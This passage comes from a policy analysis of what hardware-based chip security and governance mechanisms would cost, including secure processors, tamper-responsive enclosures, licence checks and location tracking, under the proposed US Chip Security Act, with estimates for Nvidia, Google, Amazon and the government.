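Memory prices show that buyers sometimes do accept large cost increases. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that the investment firm Bernstein expects the newest high-bandwidth memory to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, about triple its earlier price, and expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to buyers. A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes, so its memory would cost about $15,300, an increase of roughly $10,000. Memory already makes up 26% of the price of a Rubin rack, up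 from 9% in the previous generation, according to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Buyers can't run large models without the memory, so they have a reason to accept this increase that they wouldn't have for an enclosure.

The same parts would take a larger share of profit from a maker with thinner margins. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and production. Epoch AI's median price for a TPU v7 is $12,000 and its production cost is about $5,000, which leaves Broadcom a gross profit of $7,000. The high estimate for an enclosed guarantee processor, at the same volume and area cost as for the B200, would take 15% of that profit, compared with 3.7% for Nvidia. It would also equal almost 9% of the price, well above the threshold for hardware that regulation requires.

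Lost performance, by contrast, costs less on a lower-priced chip. One percent of a TPU v7's price is $120, about a third of the figure for a B200. A maker with low prices therefore loses less by giving up computing area and more by adding parts, so it has a stronger reason to put governance circuits on the main die instead of adding a separate enclosure to each chip.

Amazon is in effect both maker and buyer of Trainium2. It designs the chip, pays about $4,000 for each one and installs them in its own data centers. The high enclosure estimate would raise that cost by a quarter. Epoch AI counts about 1.5 Trainium2 chips as equal to one H100, so Amazon would need about three enclosures for every two that an H100 owner needed for the same computing power. Sealing a whole rack would lower the added cost if the larger enclosure cost less than the many small ones it replaced.

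Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's customers get less performance per dollar than some custom chips offer, because Nvidia's margin is relatively high. They buy from Nvidia anyway, so a $29 secure processor is unlikely to make them switch suppliers. A $4,000 price increase for an enclosure might make them switch if the rule applied only to Nvidia.

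## What costs do governments, chipmakers and critics count?

The official cost estimate for the leading American chip security bill does not cover hardware, and the chip industry calls such features costly without giving a figure. Most of the public argument is about costs that engineering estimates leave out, especially lost foreign sales. A 1% loss of sales would cost Nvidia more than ten times as much as adding a secure processor.

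### What the official estimate covers

The Chip Security Act would require companies that export advanced AI chips to have some way of checking that the chips haven't ended up in countries such as China. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill's mandate on private companies would cost them less than $214 million a year. That figure is a threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, a law about the burdens that federal rules create, rather than a price for the hardware, and it applies here to only one part of the bill.

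The Congressional Budget Office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates, even if they require a security mechanism on the chip, because exporters already need a licence for these chips and the government doesn't have to grant it. The mandate it does count applies to companies that don't need a licence but help to make, sell or transfer the chips. They would have to give the Commerce Department information on request, and the budget office expects them to have it readily available. The estimate doesn't include the cost of circuits, firmware, servers or enclosures.

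Hardware costs alone could come close to the threshold or well exceed it. Nvidia sells about seven million accelerators a year at its recent rate. Putting a secure processor in all of them would cost $203 million a year at the high estimate of $29 each. An enclosed guarantee processor in each would cost $427 million a year even at the low estimate of $61.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the government's own work would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Their listed duties don't include inspecting data centers or running licence servers.

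### The proposed cost study

A proper government study may follow. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised version of the bill to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have to analyse the cost of chip security mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days of the law taking effect. A final rule would follow within a year. It would have to be consistent with the report's recommendations, so a finding of high costs could narrow it. An earlier committee version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable".

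The first report might contain little about governance blocks, because Huizenga's definition of a security mechanism includes on-site audits, signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, and location checks in software or firmware. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or location checks that need physical changes to a chip. It also doesn't apply to chips in the United States.

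In later, more relevant studies, the department would have to assess methods of preventing tampering and unauthorised use, first within two years and then annually for three more. It would have to estimate what these methods would cost, how they would affect performance, whether they risked introducing new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. The department could then require better mechanisms, or waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

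The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the joint version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that this was the first time Scott had signalled support.

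On 4 December, the joint text had yet to be released, so it was not clear whether it would keep the cost study. If the bill becomes law by the end of the year with Huizenga's deadlines, the first cost report will be due by the end of July 2027 and the first study of tamper prevention by the end of 2028.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that goes further, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator, and the system would check the licence before the chip could connect. Chipmakers might be able to do this with firmware, but stopping a determined owner from bypassing the check would probably require new circuitry.

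### What chipmakers say

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) is the industry's main public objection. In it, John Neuffer, the association's chief executive, opposed "complex, costly, and unproven security features" and called the proposed mechanisms "potentially infeasible". The statement gives no cost figure.

Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives seem to have been more positive in private. According to Newsroom America, Foster recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". This is one politician's account, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. It is also only about whether tracking is possible, so Nvidia's representatives could have thought tracking was easy to build but bad for business.

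Nvidia has already developed some of the software, so an estimate of the bill's cost should leave out that work. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their accelerators across data centers and can indicate which country a chip is in. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool for customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, so the tool may not be secure enough to satisfy a strict rule.

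AMD has been quieter. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed the bill nor endorsed it. It found that their main concern was how foreign buyers would see the features, rather than the technical cost. This fits the engineering estimates, in which most blocks add well under 1% to an accelerator's price. None of the positions the paper describes includes a number.

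The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) expects a secure system to be difficult, slow and expensive to develop. A version built purely in hardware would be harder to defeat than firmware, but it would cost more per chip and take up die area that could hold more cores. Rohlf gives no figures for the added cost or the die area. Fixing a flaw would also be harder than usual because the chips may belong to the people the system is meant to control.

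### Performance, vulnerabilities and trust

CSIS warns that security features could increase power use, heat and delay, but it doesn't measure them. The warning applies more to FlexHEG, with its encrypted links and sealed enclosure, than to a licence check, which uses very little energy.

The think tank says that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million on a 5-nanometre process and may exceed $700 million at 3 nanometres. The $10–100 million guessed for the security blocks would be 2–20% of a $500 million design. Spread over millions of chips, that would add too little to the price for most buyers to notice, but it would be a noticeable part of the engineering budget.

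CSIS estimates that location checks would cost less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers. The range reflects only uncertainty about how many servers the network needs, since both ends come to $25,000 per server a year. The servers would cost $10–50 million over four years, so the IAPS estimate of under $1 million to set up and run such a system looks too low. Even $12.5 million a year, though, is less than $2 for each accelerator Nvidia sells.

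The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, is more worried about attackers. Makers sell the same chips to American and allied users, so a flaw in the security mechanism could reveal the locations of sensitive computers or let an attacker shut them down. Older chips might keep the flaw after makers fixed it in newer ones. The group also expects extra components, higher power use and slower processing, but gives no dollar figures.

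Its main precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994, an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in this access system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The bugs that researchers keep finding in Caliptra also support the general concern, but accelerators already contain secure processors that could have such bugs. The added risk comes mainly from giving someone outside the data center the power to stop a chip.

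The group was writing about an earlier version of the bill, which would have had the government study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. Huizenga's amendment does less to encourage a kill switch. The objection still applies to Petrie's off-switch, and perhaps to Foster's planned bill.

CSIS cites the Clipper chip, the F-35 fighter jet and Nvidia's H20 to argue that buyers might turn to other suppliers. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35, partly because of concerns about American control through its software, but also because of cost and a wish for independence. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an accelerator designed for China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

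The H20 case shows that suspicion can cause trouble even if a chip has no such feature, but China's reaction is a poor guide to what Japan or France would do. Clipper is a better example of buyers rejecting a product, though it threatened the secrecy of their messages, which a licence check doesn't have to do. None of the three examples shows what share of accelerator sales Nvidia could expect to lose.

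### Delays, outages and lost sales

CSIS says that major design changes typically take two to three years, while the original bill allowed six months for location checks. Huizenga's amendment avoids this problem in its initial rule, which is limited to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. For the later mechanisms, it sets a deadline for the government to act but guarantees chipmakers no minimum notice. A rule issued mid-design could force a company to delay its next chip or stop exporting it.

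Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter was $107.6 billion, or about $36 billion a month. The cost of a month's delay depends on what buyers do in the meantime.

| Buyers' response to a one-month delay | Cost to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Wait and buy the new chip a month later | $0.3 billion, at an assumed 10% annual cost of capital |
| Buy the older generation instead | $6.9 billion in revenue, from the earlier Rubin example |
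| Buy nothing from Nvidia that month | $36 billion in revenue |

The last row is an upper limit, since a problem with one chip wouldn't stop Nvidia from selling everything else. If a governance block added a 5% chance (an invented figure) of the $6.9 billion loss, the expected loss would be $345 million, or $69 for each of five million accelerators. That is almost twice the high estimate for the direct cost of 10,000 security blocks.

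No one has published an estimate of what the licence service would cost, but a rough calculation is possible. A million accelerators with 1,000 security blocks each would need about 23,000 signatures a second. If one hardware security module can make 5,000 a second, five modules are enough, and four sites with five modules each would provide plenty of backup. At $30,000 per module, the equipment would cost $600,000. Thirty people to run the service around the clock would cost $9 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each. The five-year total is about $46 million, or $46 per accelerator, nearly all of it for staff. With five million accelerators, the cost would fall to about $10 each. These totals are guesses because the staffing and module speed are assumptions.

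An outage could quickly cost as much as the service itself. A $35,000 accelerator that lasts four years costs its owner about $1 an hour, so stopping a million of them for a day would waste $24 million of computing time, not counting harm to the owners' customers. Longer licences would let the chips work through an outage, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

Companies would also need people to handle false alarms, audits and customers' questions. CSIS lists export compliance, incident response and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams, but doesn't estimate what they would cost. A team of 50 at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or about $2 for each accelerator Nvidia sells. The cost per chip would be higher for a small chipmaker, which might need almost as many people.

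Lost foreign sales could cost much more. China is no longer the main concern, because Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from it. Faisal puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips there at $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2% of total revenue. The sales at risk are in countries that can still buy the best accelerators. If distrust reduced Nvidia's data-center sales by 1%, the company would lose about $1.1 billion in revenue and $800 million in gross profit each quarter. That is $400–500 per accelerator sold, compared with a high estimate of $29 for a secure processor.

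### Could the hardware pay for itself?

Six companies that support the Chip Security Act predicted in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders that it would bring more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of the six, GeoComply, sells location checks to online services. Its chief executive, Kip Levin, argued that proof of a chip's location would give policymakers the confidence to approve larger deals. NBC News points out that the signatories would probably benefit from the requirements themselves.

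Nvidia could cover the cost of a small block with few extra sales. Five million secure processors at $29 each would cost $145 million. Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $28,600 on each B200, so about 5,100 extra sales, or 0.1% of the five million, would cover that cost. Covering the cost of the most expensive enclosed guarantee processor would take about 184,000 extra sales, or 3.7%. These figures assume that Nvidia can make the extra accelerators without diverting them from other buyers.

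The government would have to relax export rules for this to happen. Huizenga's amendment calls for recommendations on more flexible rules for chips with security mechanisms, but it doesn't promise any changes. The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to increase the number of export licences that the government denies. The bill leaves most of the details to regulators, but the forecast still weakens the case for counting faster approvals as a benefit.

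The bill's sponsors don't claim that tracking would be perfect, and a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton concedes that "no tool is foolproof". Officials have little reason to approve more exports because of a mechanism they don't trust, so a cheap location check might bring fewer new sales than a more expensive secure processor.

Voluntary adoption might keep more of the commercial benefit than a mandate. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify their chips' locations, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers suspicious. CSIS recommends simpler export conditions for buyers who agree to verification. Nvidia's new requirement for Fleet Intelligence will give some evidence of how foreign customers react when a supplier requires monitoring, although they may object more strongly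 to hardware they can't remove.

Advocates of on-chip governance also argue that the same hardware could protect model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training an AI model. A secure processor can keep the weights encrypted until it has checked that the accelerator is running approved software, and a tamper-responsive enclosure would protect the decryption keys. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model might be willing to pay $1,000 per accelerator for this protection.

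However, much of that protection is already available. Nvidia sells accelerators with confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a customer's work, and Rohlf suggests it could be the basis for a governance system. Only protection beyond what customers can already buy should count as an offset. A simple licence check may add almost none. A good enclosure could add valuable protection against someone with physical access to the machine, but no published estimate shows how much developers would pay for it.
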